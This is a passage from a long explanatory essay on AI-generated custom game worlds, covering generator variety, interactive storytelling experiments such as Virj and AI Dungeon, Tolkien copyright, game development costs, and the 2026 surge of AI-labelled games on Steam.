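They also resemble the worlds that players build for each other in games such as *Fortnite* and *Roblox*. In January 2026 Wizards of the Coast (2026) announced a set of *Fortnite* islands based on *Dungeons & Dragons*, which it publishes. Two studios of long-time fans built the islands. They put their own ideas into them, but made them for anyone to play.

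### Ten thousand bowls of oatmeal

Kate Compton, who worked on *Spore*, a 2008 game with generated planets and creatures, uses oatmeal to explain the trouble with random variety. A cook can pour 10,000 bowls of oatmeal, each unique because every oat is in a different place, but people won't notice the differences.

Suppose a program makes hobbit-holes from 8 door colours, 6 window layouts, 10 hill shapes and 12 gardens. It can make 8 × 6 × 10 × 12 = 5,760 different houses, but all of them combine the same 36 parts. If the program picks the parts at random, a visitor will on average have seen all 8 door colours after about 22 houses and all 12 gardens after about 37.

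According to Game Developer, Compton dealt with this on *Spore* by looking through as many generated planets as she could and listing the seeds that gave good ones. That is worth doing when one person's sorting serves millions of players. If a world were made for one customer, that customer would have to do the sorting and would then know what was in it.

A written request gets a world partly out of this problem. Rabii and Cook (2023), in *Why Oatmeal is Cheap*, proved a link between the number of things a generator can make and the complexity of the most complex one. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the thing. An upper limit is easy to derive. If a generator is g bits long and can make N different worlds, then anyone can describe one of those worlds by giving the generator and the world's number on the list, so

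complexity of a world ≤ g + log₂ N, plus a small constant.

A typical 32-bit seed allows about 4.3 billion worlds, but it adds at most 32 bits of information to any one of them. Everything else comes from the generator, which is the same for every player. A 100-word request has about 600 letters and spaces. English carries very roughly one bit per letter, because so much of it is predictable, so the request adds around 600 bits, and its content also means something to the person who wrote it.

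But more complexity doesn't make a world more interesting. Random static is about as complex as a picture can be, and it is dull. A request also shapes only what it mentions. If a thousand fans send Tolkien's first sentence, the model will fill in the rest with its usual choices, and the thousand villages will probably have a lot in common. AI fiction, for example, has many heroines called Elara. A longer request would help, but writing one takes the time and thought that Karpathy wanted to save.

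Emily Short, who writes interactive fiction, gave a more practical answer in *Bowls of Oatmeal and Text Generation* (2016). Short argues that players soon ignore variation unrelated to what they do in the game. In one of Short's own games, the player trains a robot, and the generated text changes with what the robot is taught. If the player shows her a book about cowgirls, she starts talking in a funny accent, and if she learns botany, she gets very specific about the apples in her apple pie. By this standard, someone who asks for a miller who cheats at cards should also get a card game and a way to catch him cheating.

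Willison quotes a harsher complaint from Felix Nolan, who objected on TikTok to a space game in which the same laboratory and the same robot factory appear on planet after planet. Nolan said there was "so much to explore and nothing to find", because nobody had put anything there for a reason. In a custom world, the player's request can supply some of the reasons. The miller cheats because the player wanted him to, but that means the player already knows he cheats. Players can't keep secrets from themselves as a designer could, so the model has to generate the surprises, and its usual patterns reappear in them.

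### What a part in the story needs

Karpathy suggested that the user could play the protagonist or a side character. The side character is easier to provide, because the story can go on without that character. Bilbo's party takes place whether or not the player brings a present, so the program can run the book's events on a schedule.

A player who controls the protagonist can make choices that don't fit the book's plot. In the novel, Frodo leaves Bag End on 23 September, and that same evening a Black Rider comes to Hobbiton asking for him. If the player's Frodo stays in for supper, the program can have the Rider knock on the door, and the plot can continue. If he hands over the Ring, most of the remaining plot no longer applies. Twenty choices with two options each lead to 2^20 versions of the story, more than a million. Writers of ordinary games therefore merge the branches, so different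 choices soon lead back to the same scene. A language model can write a new scene for any branch, but it needs a record of what happened in the earlier scenes.

The characters also have to talk and remember what the player said. The novelist Neal Stephenson tried this with the company Inworld AI in late 2022 and early 2023 and wrote about it in *Virj*. Virj is a talking guide to an imaginary city in the world of Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. Players spoke to him aloud, a language model wrote his answers, and a game engine gave him a face and a voice.

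The conversations were impressive at first but then kept returning to the same points. Virj had no goals, so the conversations had no direction. To fix this, Stephenson wrote a script as a rough outline and let the model improvise within it. The engineers built three versions of Virj's "brain", one that followed the script closely and two with more freedom.

Virj was also bad at directions. As Stephenson explains, it's easy to write a short program that works out whether 45th Street in Manhattan is uptown of 23rd, but the team had to teach the model the layout of Virj's city through a great many sentences about what was where, and this didn't work well. Today's models would do much better, but it still seems sensible to use AI for the characters' minds, the game engine for space and writers for the story, as Stephenson concluded. In Hobbiton, the engine would store the mill's location, the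 model would generate the miller's lines, and a writer would make sure that the party ends with Bilbo vanishing.

Hidden Door, a company that makes AI role-playing games set in existing fictional worlds, arrived at a similar division. In PC Gamer's *I saw the first major 'AI game' coming to PC*, its co-founder Hilary Mason says people wrote or edited "tens of thousands" of story elements by hand. The program combines them during play and stores the set-ups, payoffs and subplots as data, so it can track which set-ups still need a payoff. This takes a lot of human work for something that is supposed to be nearly free, although the same elements are reused for every player. A newer model could perhaps write such an outline itself before play starts, but it would still need somewhere to store it.

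### Pride and Prejudice in Fortnite

Stephenson later co-founded Whenere, which announced in October 2026 that it was bringing Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* to *Fortnite*. *Fortnite Will Give Kids What They've Always Wanted* (MacLeod, 2026) reports that users will choose a location from the book, such as the country house Netherfield Park, script the characters' movements and add dialogue. They can write the lines themselves or with help from AI, then publish the scene on Whenere's *Fortnite* island for other people to watch.

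Whenere uses AI for much of the furnishing. According to Google Cloud, its programme of choice, Dreamlands, turns a plain-language description into a complete 3D world in minutes. The artist Karen Laur, another co-founder, found it especially useful for matching the wood on a very large number of chairs.

Whenere makes custom stories but sets them in a standard world. Everyone gets the same Netherfield, and the user supplies the plot. This avoids most of the problems with Virj, because scripted characters don't need to remember anything and can't go off topic, but it leaves the user to do the work of making the story. Stephenson's earlier plan for Whenere let people step into the book, play a role and talk to the characters, which is much closer to Karpathy's idea. The version announced for *Fortnite* is mainly a tool for making scenes to watch.

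MacLeod, who has covered *Fortnite* for years, asks who it is for. Whenere says it is for fan fiction writers, because Austen is among their favourite sources. They are a sensible first audience because they already enjoy putting their own stories into someone else's world, but it is less clear whether they want to do so in *Fortnite*.

### What Latitude's characters remember

AI Dungeon, a text game from the company Latitude, has let people play a story of their own since 2019. The player types any action, and a language model writes what happens next. Nick Walton, who made the game as a student, explains in The NFX Podcast's *How AI Is Rewriting Video Games w/ Nick Walton* that the idea came from playing *Dungeons & Dragons* with family. An investor in Latitude owns the podcast, so the questions are friendly.

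AI Dungeon meets Karpathy's standard for freedom but not for scenery. A player can be a side character, the hero or the dragon. Its weak point is memory. At every turn, the program sends the model the recent story plus notes on the plot and characters, all within a limit that depends on the subscription. *AI Dungeon Alternative* (Shailleen, 2026) lists these limits. The post promotes a competitor, but its numbers come from Latitude's own help pages. The last column is an estimate that assumes 500 tokens of notes and 150 tokens per turn.

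| Subscription | Limit in tokens | Turns the model can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 2,000 | 10 |
| Adventurer | 4,000 | 23 |
| Champion | 8,000 | 50 |
| Legend | 16,000 | 103 |
| Mythic | 32,000 | 210 |

On the free plan, an innkeeper the player insulted eleven turns ago may greet them as a friend. Latitude has added automatic summaries and a memory bank to reduce this forgetting. The player may still end up rewriting the notes by hand, which Shailleen compares to being the game's bookkeeper.

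These limits come more from cost than from what models can do. *The Lord of the Rings* has about 480,000 words, or roughly 640,000 tokens, so it fits within Opus 5's million-token limit. Rereading the novel from the cache before each of the miller's replies would cost 32 cents a time, or $64 for an evening of 200 replies. A cheaper design would send the model only the passages about the mill and a list of what the player has done.

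Latitude's newer project, Voyage, is a role-playing platform that adds such a layer around the language model. Google Cloud's *Building the future of 3D worlds and interactive play with Gemini* calls it an "AI World Engine" and mentions experiences that go straight from a prompt to play. This source is an advertisement for a talk and gives no evidence of how well Voyage remembers anything.

Walton also had to deal with players putting private things into their stories, a problem that studios with a single shared world rarely have. Latitude at first moderated much as a social network does, by flagging forbidden content and banning users, and players felt this invaded their privacy. The company took a couple of years to settle on limiting what the AI will write and leaving players free within those limits. Any service that fits worlds to individuals will collect similar material.

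### A library with every possible book

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, used it to build a walkable version of "The Library of Babel", Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library that contains every possible book. Each book has 410 pages of 40 lines, with about 80 characters a line, drawn from 25 symbols. That makes 1,312,000 characters a book and 25^1,312,000 books.

The story suits code well. Borges describes one six-sided room and repeats it endlessly, so a program needs only the room and a rule that turns a book's position into its text. The story has no plot to break and only one important character, the narrator, so it doesn't test whether a program can handle plot and characters, which Karpathy's forecast depends on most. A book with many opinionated characters, such as The Lord of the Rings, would be far harder.

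Every book in the Library is unique, but nearly all of them are gibberish, so most would seem alike to a reader. The Library contains a perfect book for each reader, but picking out one book among 25^1,312,000 takes about 6.1 million bits, exactly as much information as the book itself can hold. A reader would generally have to supply the equivalent of the whole text to find it. Requests for custom worlds have a milder form of this problem, because the model has to guess whatever the customer leaves out.

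### Do people want worlds of their own?

Astrocade, a platform for casual games that users make with AI's help, reached 10 million monthly players in October (Takahashi, 2026, *Astrocade hits 10M monthly players for its AI-assisted UGC casual games platform*). Zwiezen (2026), in *AI-Generated Games Platform Already Has 10 Million Monthly Users*, calls the games slop but concedes that millions of people don't seem to care.

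Playing a stranger's AI game is different from ordering one, though. Google Cloud's *Verse8*, a customer story about a platform that turns prompts into games, reports more than 3 million daily users and more than 3,000 creators. That is about one creator for every thousand daily users, which suggests that nearly everyone would rather play what somebody else has made. The page also reports 40% creator retention without giving the period, and that figure would mean something very different after a week than after a year. The page is marketing, and its figures are inconsistent, since it also gives the number of creators as 2,000.

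AI Dungeon is better evidence, because its players get a story of their own. Walton says about 100,000 people played it within a day or so of its release, and the podcast's host puts the number at 400,000 soon after. Some players now pay every month, so there is a market for personal stories, at least in text, where the wait is a few seconds and readers imagine the pictures themselves.

Surveys are much less favorable to AI. Quantic Foundry, which studies what players enjoy, surveyed about 1,800 of them in late 2025 and found that roughly 85% had a negative view of generative AI in games. The respondents care enough about games to volunteer for surveys, so they probably aren't typical of the people on Astrocade. They were also judging AI in games in general, which mostly means games that studios sell. Someone can resent AI art in a $70 game and still enjoy a Hobbiton made with AI for fun.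 But these objections matter, because the people who care most about games would be the natural first customers for custom ones.

In September, people on X began using AI to put famous games inside other famous games. In *Modders, Please Stop Putting Games Inside Other Games With AI*, Zollner (2026) lists Mario fighting the bosses of *Elden Ring*, and *Skate 3* inside *Modern Warfare 2* inside *Minecraft*. The posts got thousands of likes and millions of views, but Zollner doubts that anyone wants to play the results. That doubt matters for Karpathy's forecast because "GTA Hobbiton" is also a mash-up.

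A modder could reply that a mod only has to please its maker, and that one good evening is enough for a mod that apparently took only a few hours to make. Zollner's question still applies to the maker, because a mash-up is a joke and people usually enjoy a joke once. The most useful number would be the share of people who order a world and come back to it after the first session, which views, likes and monthly players don't measure.

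A world fitted to one player also has to compete with the best games ever made. In a 2025 post that Willison quotes, John Carmack, who co-created *Doom*, predicted that a prompt would one day produce a whole game, but that dedicated teams would still make far better ones.

If everyone had a private world, players would also lose the shared experience of a game. They couldn't look up where the key is, compare endings or argue about the final boss. Strangers' AI pictures can be tedious, and a long account of someone's personal Hobbiton might be even more so.

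One reply is to make the custom world shared, as Spawn does. Sharing the code also works. The day after Willison released the strategy game Battle Drones for anyone to reuse, Gabriel Turpin published *Panache*, a version set in a steampunk France of around 1900, with airships, new buildings and French-influenced music. The rules are mostly the same, so players of the two games still have plenty to talk about.

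A shared book may be the best way to give people with different custom worlds something to talk about. *Dungeons & Dragons* groups have for decades compared how the same published adventures went differently at each table. Two people with different Hobbitons both know Bilbo, the Ring and what is supposed to happen at the party, so both understand "my Frodo stayed for supper". That is a good reason to base custom worlds on famous books, but many of those books are under copyright.

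### Who owns Middle-earth

The Tolkien Estate controls the copyright in the books. Tolkien sold the film and merchandising rights to *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Hobbit* to United Artists in 1969. Those rights now belong to Middle-earth Enterprises, which licenses video games based on the two books. The Swedish games group Embracer bought the company in 2022. The Estate kept some television rights, which is why Amazon dealt with the Estate over *The Rings of Power*. Warner Bros. owns Peter Jackson's films, including their designs.

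The boundaries aren't always clear. In 2012 the Estate sued Warner and the company that then held the merchandising rights over online slot machines, arguing that Tolkien had sold the rights to physical merchandise but not to digital gambling. The parties settled in 2017.

Anyone selling a Hobbiton game would therefore need a licence from Middle-earth Enterprises. If its Bag End looked like the one in the films, as Karpathy's does, Warner might object as well. If the game were called "GTA Hobbiton", the owners of *Grand Theft Auto* might also object, at least to the name, although nobody owns the idea of an open world where players steal things.

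Copyright in the novel ends at very different times:

| Place | Length of copyright | *The Lord of the Rings* becomes free |
|---|---|---|
| China, New Zealand | 50 years after the author's death | 1 January 2024 |
| India | 60 years after death | 1 January 2034 |
| European Union, United Kingdom | 70 years after death | 1 January 2044 |
| United States | 95 years after publication | 1 January 2050 (the third volume in 2051) |

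Copyright in New Zealand lasts 50 years after an author's death, and Tolkien died in 1973, so people there can already use the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. They can't freely use Jackson's films, and if they put a game online, people can play it in countries where the book is still under copyright. Translations have their own copyright too. *The Hobbit*, whose first page describes Bag End's round green door, enters the US public domain in 2033, 17 years before the opening of *The Lord of the Rings*. Trademarks can last indefinitely, so selling a game with "Hobbit" in the title may stay risky even then.

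Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself. Borges's text is under copyright in much of the world until the end of 2056, but anyone may build a library of all possible books. Anyone may also use the idea of small people who live in hills and like their food. In the 1970s, after complaints on behalf of the rights holders, *Dungeons & Dragons* kept its hobbits but renamed them "halflings".

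### Playing alone and publishing

Keeping a world private greatly lowers the legal risk but doesn't always remove it. In the United States, copyright covers making an adaptation as well as publishing it, so the maker would have to rely on fair use. A court would consider the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much of it was taken and the effect on the market. Using one sentence from a book for an evening's private amusement looks favourable on most of these factors. German law lets people make many adaptations without permission if they don't publish or exploit them, but it is stricter about filming a work, and an animated scene might count as filming. Britain introduced an exception for private copying in 2014, but a court struck it down the following year.

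In practice, rights holders can't see what people do at home and have little to gain from suing them. Publishing a work makes it visible and gives them more reason to sue. Demetrious Polychron wrote and sold an unauthorised sequel to *The Lord of the Rings*, and in 2023 a US court ordered the destruction of every copy. Free fan fiction carries less risk, because rights holders mostly leave it alone. Karpathy's scene is closer to free fan fiction, but he did publish it, and if the audio includes a reading of Tolkien's sentence, the scene copies the text as well as the setting.

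The company that runs the model isn't a private user, even if its customer is. Early in 2026, people used Google's Genie to make worlds that looked like Nintendo's. According to IGN, Google then stopped Genie from generating worlds based on Mario, citing the "interests of third-party content providers" in a message to users. OpenAI had a similar problem with its video model Sora 2 and promised rights holders more control. Less than two months later, Disney announced a deal to license 200 of its characters to OpenAI.

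A licensed Hobbiton on demand could therefore have to follow the brand's rules as well as the player's wishes. Hidden Door already has to follow its licensors' wishes, and PC Gamer gives the example that SpongeBob is a vegetarian. "GTA Hobbiton" suggests a game where players can run over hobbits with a stolen cart, and Tolkien's rights holders might well refuse to allow that.

### Who owns a world that AI made

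In the United States, quite possibly nobody owns the copyright in a world generated from prompts. Copyright requires a human author, and in 2025 the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally don't give people enough control over the result to count as its author. People can still own what they add, such as dialogue they wrote or the way they selected and arranged the parts. But an unlicensed adaptation gets no protection for any part that uses the original unlawfully, so Karpathy's Hobbiton would have a weak claim to copyright for both reasons.

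Some other countries offer broader copyright protection. A 1988 British law gives 50 years of copyright in a computer-generated work to the person who made the arrangements needed to create it, although the government has considered scrapping the rule. In 2023 a Beijing court protected an AI-generated picture because its maker had made real choices about the prompts and settings.

This matters to a company like Whenere because a rival may be free to copy furniture that AI designed, though not scripts that users wrote. It doesn't matter to someone who plays a world for one evening and deletes it.

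Books in the public domain avoid most of these problems. Austen died in 1817, and Americans can use anything published before 1931, so the makers of Netherfield or Wonderland need no licence for the book, and users can publish what they make. Later adaptations are off limits. A model that has learned what Mr Darcy looks like from film stills could copy a costume that belongs to a studio, just as Opus 5 gave Bag End its film roof. Stephenson chose *Pride and Prejudice* partly because so many people love it and partly because it consists largely of people standing around talking, which is cheap to animate. Hollywood deals tie up the rights to his own novels, so Whenere couldn't easily have started with those.

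## What cheap worlds would change for studios, small makers and players

A developer who charges $60 an hour and spends two weeks on a custom scene costs $4,800, which is 480 times the $10 price of Karpathy's Hobbiton. But hardly anyone commissions a game world. People buy finished games and split the cost of making them with millions of other buyers.

### What big and small games cost

*Grand Theft Auto VI*, the game that "GTA Hobbiton" would have to live up to, came out on 19 November. *Grand Theft Auto VI defies entertainment economics* (Fischer, 2026) says it is probably the most expensive video game ever made. *The staggering cost behind the development of Rockstar's record-breaking GTA VI* (Maxam, 2026) repeats a Bloomberg estimate that it cost more than $1 billion to develop. Analysts expected it to sell 40 million copies in four months. It sold 49 million in less than a week, for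 about $4 billion, according to *GRAND THEFT AUTO VI Made $4 Billion in Biggest Launch EVER* (Harshbarger, 2026).

Studios rarely publish their budgets, but Kotaku's *Call Of Duty Keeps Getting More Expensive To Make* reports one from lawsuit filings. *Call of Duty: Black Ops Cold War* cost $700 million over the life of the game and sold about 30 million copies.

*Peak*, a 2025 game about climbing a mountain with friends, is at the other end of the scale. The small studios Landfall and Aggro Crab made most of it in a month for under $200,000, according to Inverse. It was that year's second best-selling new game on Steam, the largest shop for PC games. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026) puts its sales at 15.7 million copies, at $8 each.

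| | Cost to make | Copies | Cost per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grand Theft Auto VI* | over $1 billion (estimate) | 49 million so far | about $20 |
| *Black Ops Cold War* | $700 million | about 30 million | about $23 |
| *Peak* | under $200,000 | 15.7 million in 2025 | about 1 cent |
| Hobbiton, if only one person wanted it | about $10 | 1 | $10 |

A private Hobbiton costs half as much per person to make as *Grand Theft Auto VI* does at the moment, but Rockstar's cost per person falls with every copy it sells and would be $5 at 200 million copies.

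However, the average buyer of *Grand Theft Auto VI* paid about $80 for access to a billion dollars' worth of work, while someone who orders a private world for $10 gets only $10 worth. Rockstar can have somebody spend a year on the police cars because 49 million people will see them.

### The price of an hour

A player can also compare prices by the hour. A $70 game that lasts 50 hours costs $1.40 an hour. To match that, a $10 world made for one person has to hold that person's interest for about 7.1 hours. Nobody could spend that long in Karpathy's scene, because there is nothing to do in it. Someone who paid $10 to watch a three-minute animation once would have paid $200 an hour.

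The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If it takes three orders to get one good world, the customer has spent $30 and needs more than 21 hours of play. Ziva's monster game, at $65.64, would require 47 hours. Opus 5.5 might build the same scene for about six dollars, which would lower the figure to a little over four hours. If the price of such a scene falls to 80 cents by next August, 34 minutes would be enough.

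Price per hour is also a limited way to judge entertainment. A $15 cinema ticket for a two-hour film costs $7.50 an hour, and people still go. The $10 world would match that rate if it entertained a player for 80 minutes. People pay more for an hour they particularly want, and they might well want one in a world built around their own idea. Still, the comparison shows that a custom world has to be better than a shop game in some way or cost less than $10, because at $10 it has no price advantage over a game that a player likes and keeps playing.

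### Karpathy and the Jevons paradox

Karpathy expects people to make things that nobody would have paid for before. He linked this to the Jevons paradox in his June post about Claude Fable 5, which Willison (2026) quotes.

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because steam power had become worth using in many more places. Similarly, when something gets cheaper, people may use so much more of it that total spending on it rises.

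If the price of a custom 3D scene falls by a factor of 480, from a $4,800 commission to $10, total spending rises only if people order more than 480 times as many. Suppose 1,000 people a year used to commission one (an invented number), spending $4.8 million in total. At $10 each, matching that would take 480,000 orders, or about one for every hundred people who have bought *Grand Theft Auto VI*, which seems quite possible.

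The next price cut is harder to offset with more orders. If the price of a scene falls from $10 to 80 cents, the same customers have to order 12.5 times as many to keep spending level. Someone who used to order one world a month would need to order one every two or three days and have time to play them all.

Karpathy's examples in June were about software in general, such as dashboards, automatic code optimisation, big research projects and a test suite ten times the size. A computer can run a test suite all night with nobody watching, but a game world needs players, who have limited time. So the Jevons argument is strong for the number of worlds people make, at least at first, and weaker for the time or money they will spend on them in the long run.

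The money would also go to different companies. Most of the $8 a player pays for *Peak* goes to the studios that made it, while the $10 for a generated Hobbiton scene goes to Anthropic.

### Shumer and Carmack

Matt Shumer, the investor behind *Claude-of-Duty*, told Axios that AI will eventually make a full game as quickly as it now makes a website. A small independent team could then direct its own agents to build something as massive as *Grand Theft Auto VI*, he said. He imagines that in a couple of years, a person with a great idea could take it to Rockstar, which "funds them with the tokens to go and do it".

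Rockstar could certainly pay for the tokens, since the budget of *Grand Theft Auto VI* would cover Spawn's $3 million monthly token bill for almost 28 years. But it is odd that Shumer's creator still goes to Rockstar, because someone whose agents can make a giant game cheaply wouldn't need funding. Perhaps the creator would go for the studio's name. Buyers spent $3.79 billion on the first day, according to Rockstar Games' *Grand Theft Auto VI Shatters Entertainment Box Office Records* (2026), so a great many of them paid before they could know whether the game was any good. An unknown team with an equally large game but no famous title couldn't expect sales like that.

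In an April 2025 post that Willison (2025) reproduces, John Carmack predicted that people will be able to get a game from a prompt, but that dedicated teams will make better ones. Carmack made his first games by converting characters on graph paper into machine code by hand, a skill he now considers obsolete. He expects better tools to help the best developers, let small teams do more, and bring in people who have never made games. Everyone would have far more games to choose from at any given price.

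Carmack leaves open what will happen to jobs. Game development could go like farming, where machines let a tiny share of the old workforce feed everyone, or like social media, where very many people make things at very different scales.

The events of autumn 2026 fit Carmack's forecast well. Willison's first enjoyable vibe-coded games and the biggest game launch in history came within a month of each other, and they are plainly different kinds of game. Karpathy's forecast also fits fairly well, because no studio would have bothered to make Willison's spot-the-difference trees. The two predictions are compatible, although the games they describe would compete for players' time. Shumer's prediction has no evidence behind it so far. He argued to Axios that AI will master within a year whatever is "kind of possible" now, but a game on the scale of *Grand Theft Auto VI* isn't kind of possible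 today.

### What people in the industry think

Some studio heads think AI will soon be too common to be worth mentioning. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) quotes Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite* and the Unreal engine, as saying that AI labels on games "make no sense" because the tools will be "involved in nearly all future production". The paper also reports that he compared AI tools to game engines, which developers don't have to disclose either. Sweeney sells Unreal and would presumably like developers to use AI with it.

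Most people who work in games are much less keen. GDC (2026), the organiser of the Game Developers Conference, surveyed more than 2,300 of them, and 52% thought generative AI was bad for the industry, up from 30% a year earlier and 18% the year before that. Only 7% thought it was good. Executives were more positive, with 19% saying it was good, while visual artists were among the most negative, with 64% saying it was bad.

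Dislike of generative AI doesn't keep people from using it. In the same survey, 36% of respondents used it at work. The share was 58% at publishers and marketing firms and 30% at studios. Of those users, 81% did research or brainstorming with it, and only 35% made prototypes. GDC published these results before its conference in March, months before Opus 5 came out, so they describe an industry that used chatbots for ideas and emails. A survey taken now could have quite different results, in either direction.

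GDC also found that 82% of US respondents supported unions for game workers. United Videogame Workers-CWA, an industry-wide union, started in 2025, and about one in ten respondents belonged to an industry-wide union. Support was highest among people who had recently lost a job, so AI is only part of the reason for that support.

### The flood on Steam

If lower building costs lead people to make more games, the increase should show up on Steam, where anybody can list a game for $100, ten times what Karpathy's scene cost. Since January 2024, Valve, which owns Steam, has required developers to say whether a game contains AI-generated content. The totals come from GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

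| Year | New games | With an AI label | Share | Without a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 12% | 16,194 |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 22% | 16,493 |
| 2026, to 1 December | 29,554 | 12,311 | 42% | 17,243 |

Games with the label account for about 90% of the growth since 2024. The number without it has hardly moved.

The number of new games on Steam rose from 2,887 in September to 3,765 in October and 5,253 in November, according to Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026). More games came out that November than in all of 2016, and 53% of them had an AI label.

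Steam releases and the share of them labelled as AI have both grown faster than forecasters expected. In May the marketing blog How To Market A Game (2026) estimated that Steam would get 25,799 games this year, and it has already had nearly 4,000 more than that. In July Sulka Haro, who runs the studio Mainframe Industries, published *Three years of AI on Steam*, a census of 53,597 Steam games, under the name fragwyz. Haro projected that AI-labelled games would pass half of all releases in 2027 or 2028, but they passed half four months after the census was published.

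The jump came just after the release of Opus 5.5, in the same weeks when Willison noticed that vibe-coded games had become fun. The timing is the only evidence linking the jump to the model, and many of these games must have been in development before its release.

The label is also a poor measure of how much AI went into a game. It covers content that players see or hear, such as pictures, voices and text, but not tools that developers use behind the scenes. One AI-made texture is enough to require it, while a game whose code came entirely from Claude might not need it if a person drew the art. That may partly explain why the number of games without a label was also unusually high in November, at 2,463 compared with a 2025 monthly average of under 1,400. Karpathy's Hobbiton would be hard to classify, because Opus 5 made everything the viewer sees but did so by writing code.

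The surge in new games is already causing problems for other developers. On 30 November Valve cancelled February's Next Fest, an event where developers show free demos of upcoming games. October's event had 7,240 demos, 65% more than June's. *Valve cancels February’s Steam Next Fest as game reviews take 12 days* (Popa, 2026) reports that Valve aims to check a game within five business days but now takes up to 12. Valve blamed the number of games and did not mention AI. But it now requires developers to run a game through Steam for at least five minutes before submitting it, because it sometimes receives games that nobody has ever run that way.

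### Who plays them

Most of these games have almost no players. In November, 11,127 games, demos and add-ons came out on Steam, and only 17% ever had more than ten people playing at once, according to Alinea Analytics figures quoted by GamesRadar+. That figure is somewhat unfair, since people play add-ons inside the main game. But many games drew little attention even before this surge in releases. By mid-December 2025, 9,327 of that year's 19,112 games had fewer than ten user reviews, according to PC Gamer's *More than 19,000 games launched on Steam this year* (2025). Only 608 games from 2025, or 3%, reached 1,000 reviews, according to Wood's *A terrifying 20,282 games were released on Steam in 2025* (2026).

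How To Market A Game plays down this concern because about three quarters of the games each year come from first-time developers, hobbyists who don't expect a profit, and scammers, and Steam shows their games to hardly anyone. In the first quarter of 2026, the number of games with more than 50 reviews was up by 31%, so the market for decent games was growing too, while the number with fewer reviews was up by 48%. For each hit with at least 1,000 reviews, there were 38 games with fewer than ten, compared with 26 two years earlier.

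Haro estimates that the top 1% of games earn about 94% of the revenue, and that the median game with at least one review earns about $300. After Valve's 30% cut and the $100 listing fee, the developer has $110 left, less than two hours' pay for an American game producer. These figures are rough because Haro assumes that each review represents 30 sales at full price, but the median game would have to earn a hundred times more to provide a living.

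Games with an AI label reach 100 reviews, which Haro counts as a modest success, at only 55% of the rate of games without one, and that hasn't improved in two years. Nearly every game fails, so GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games* is only loosely correct when it summarizes the study as showing that AI games are just as likely to fail as others.

The 55% doesn't prove that AI makes a game worse. People with little time and no money for an artist are more likely to use AI images, and their games would probably have struggled anyway. Among the labelled games that flopped, 72% mentioned AI images. Successful ones more often used AI for voices and translation, which a studio adds to a game it already believes in. *Arc Raiders* and *NBA 2K27* also have the label.

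AI can still be a good bet for a developer despite the low success rate. Suppose a game made with AI costs a tenth as much as one made without it and is 55% as likely to succeed. For the same money, a developer can release ten games instead of one and expect 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 times as many successes. At that success rate, AI produces more successes per dollar whenever it cuts the cost of a game by more than 45%. That would explain why developers keep releasing such games. But the calculation fails when every developer does this, because the number of players doesn't grow as fast as the number of games.

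Players' attitudes are part of the risk. Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, found more criticism of AI in the negative reviews of labelled games. This is to be expected, since the label tells players that a game uses AI, and some developers complain that the label alone brings bad reviews. The lead on the hit game *Palworld* says its studio, Pocketpair, avoids AI because "Gamers don't want it". But Madanamootoo and Alla found that the median game in a sample of 86 labelled games had 86% positive reviews, which Steam calls "Very Positive". Unlabelled games in their study had 98%, but these were chosen from well-liked games, so the gap means little.

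None of this tests Karpathy's forecast directly, because Steam shows what happens when people offer cheap games to strangers. A Hobbiton that somebody orders for one evening never goes on Steam, and no tracker counts it.

### Small teams before and after AI

Small teams were selling more copies than large ones before agents could build much of a game. The three best-selling new games on Steam in 2025, *R.E.P.O.*, *Peak* and *Schedule I*, all came from small teams and cost under $20. Independent games made up 48% of Steam's revenue from full games in 2024, double their share in 2018.

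Big studios still earn far more than small makers. *Peak* had earned more than $55 million by the time it reached ten million copies, according to WN Hub. *Grand Theft Auto VI* earned that much every 21 minutes, on average, on its first day. But *Peak* earned at least 275 times what it cost to make, while *Grand Theft Auto VI* has so far earned about four times its estimated budget.

The games in between have the most to gain from cheaper building. Before *Peak*, Aggro Crab was working on a sequel, *Going Under 2*, but lost its publisher. The studio needed $3 million, and no investor would provide it. The studio's Nick Kaman says money for small and mid-sized studios is becoming scarce. If agents could do enough of the work to reduce the funding needed from $3 million to $500,000, some games like that one would get made. Over the next few years, that seems a more likely result of Shumer's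 vision than someone at home making games that rival Rockstar's.

Madanamootoo and Alla have measured one small part of this saving. Madanamootoo co-founded Gamers Home, a company whose AI turns a description of a game into a production plan with dozens of tasks. A producer would need one or two weeks to write one, at $2,400 to $4,800. The AI took about five minutes and cost between 27 and 58 cents. The saving is large, but it covers only the planning, and all the tasks in the plan still have to be done. One user called the tasks "good but generic". Students in the company's own programme could produce a professional-looking plan on their first day, but they couldn't reliably tell a good plan from one that only sounded good.

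Madanamootoo and Alla don't claim that AI caused the boom in small games or that it makes developers better off. They think the typical developer may end up worse off, because releases have doubled since 2020 and only about 300 of the games released in 2025 earned more than $1 million. Comparing the incomes of similar developers with and without these tools would settle the question, but nobody seems to have done that.

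### Jobs

The layoffs in the games industry started too early for AI agents to have caused most of them. According to estimates collected by Madanamootoo and Alla, about 8,500 people lost their jobs in 2022, 10,500 in 2023, 15,650 in 2024 and 9,200 in 2025, with another 4,600 by late June 2026. Layoffs peaked in 2024, when no model could have built a playable raccoon game, and continued in the first half of 2026 at about the same pace as in 2025.

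The layoffs have many other causes. Studios hired too many people during the pandemic, when people were at home playing games. The collapse of Embracer, the group that had bought Middle-earth Enterprises, accounts for about 8,000 of the job losses in 2023 and 2024. In GDC's survey, restructuring was the reason in 43% of cases, according to Outlook Respawn. Only 6% of the people affected said their company had given AI as a reason. Companies don't always tell the truth about layoffs, and AI can be behind a restructuring, but many companies would have to be hiding its role for it to be the main cause.

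The GDC survey is too old to show any effect of this year's models, and layoff counts miss people who never get hired. Beginners would be the first to notice a drop in hiring. GDC asked only 50 students, and 37 of them (74%) were worried about their job prospects. They blamed a shortage of entry-level jobs, competition from experienced people who had been laid off, and AI.

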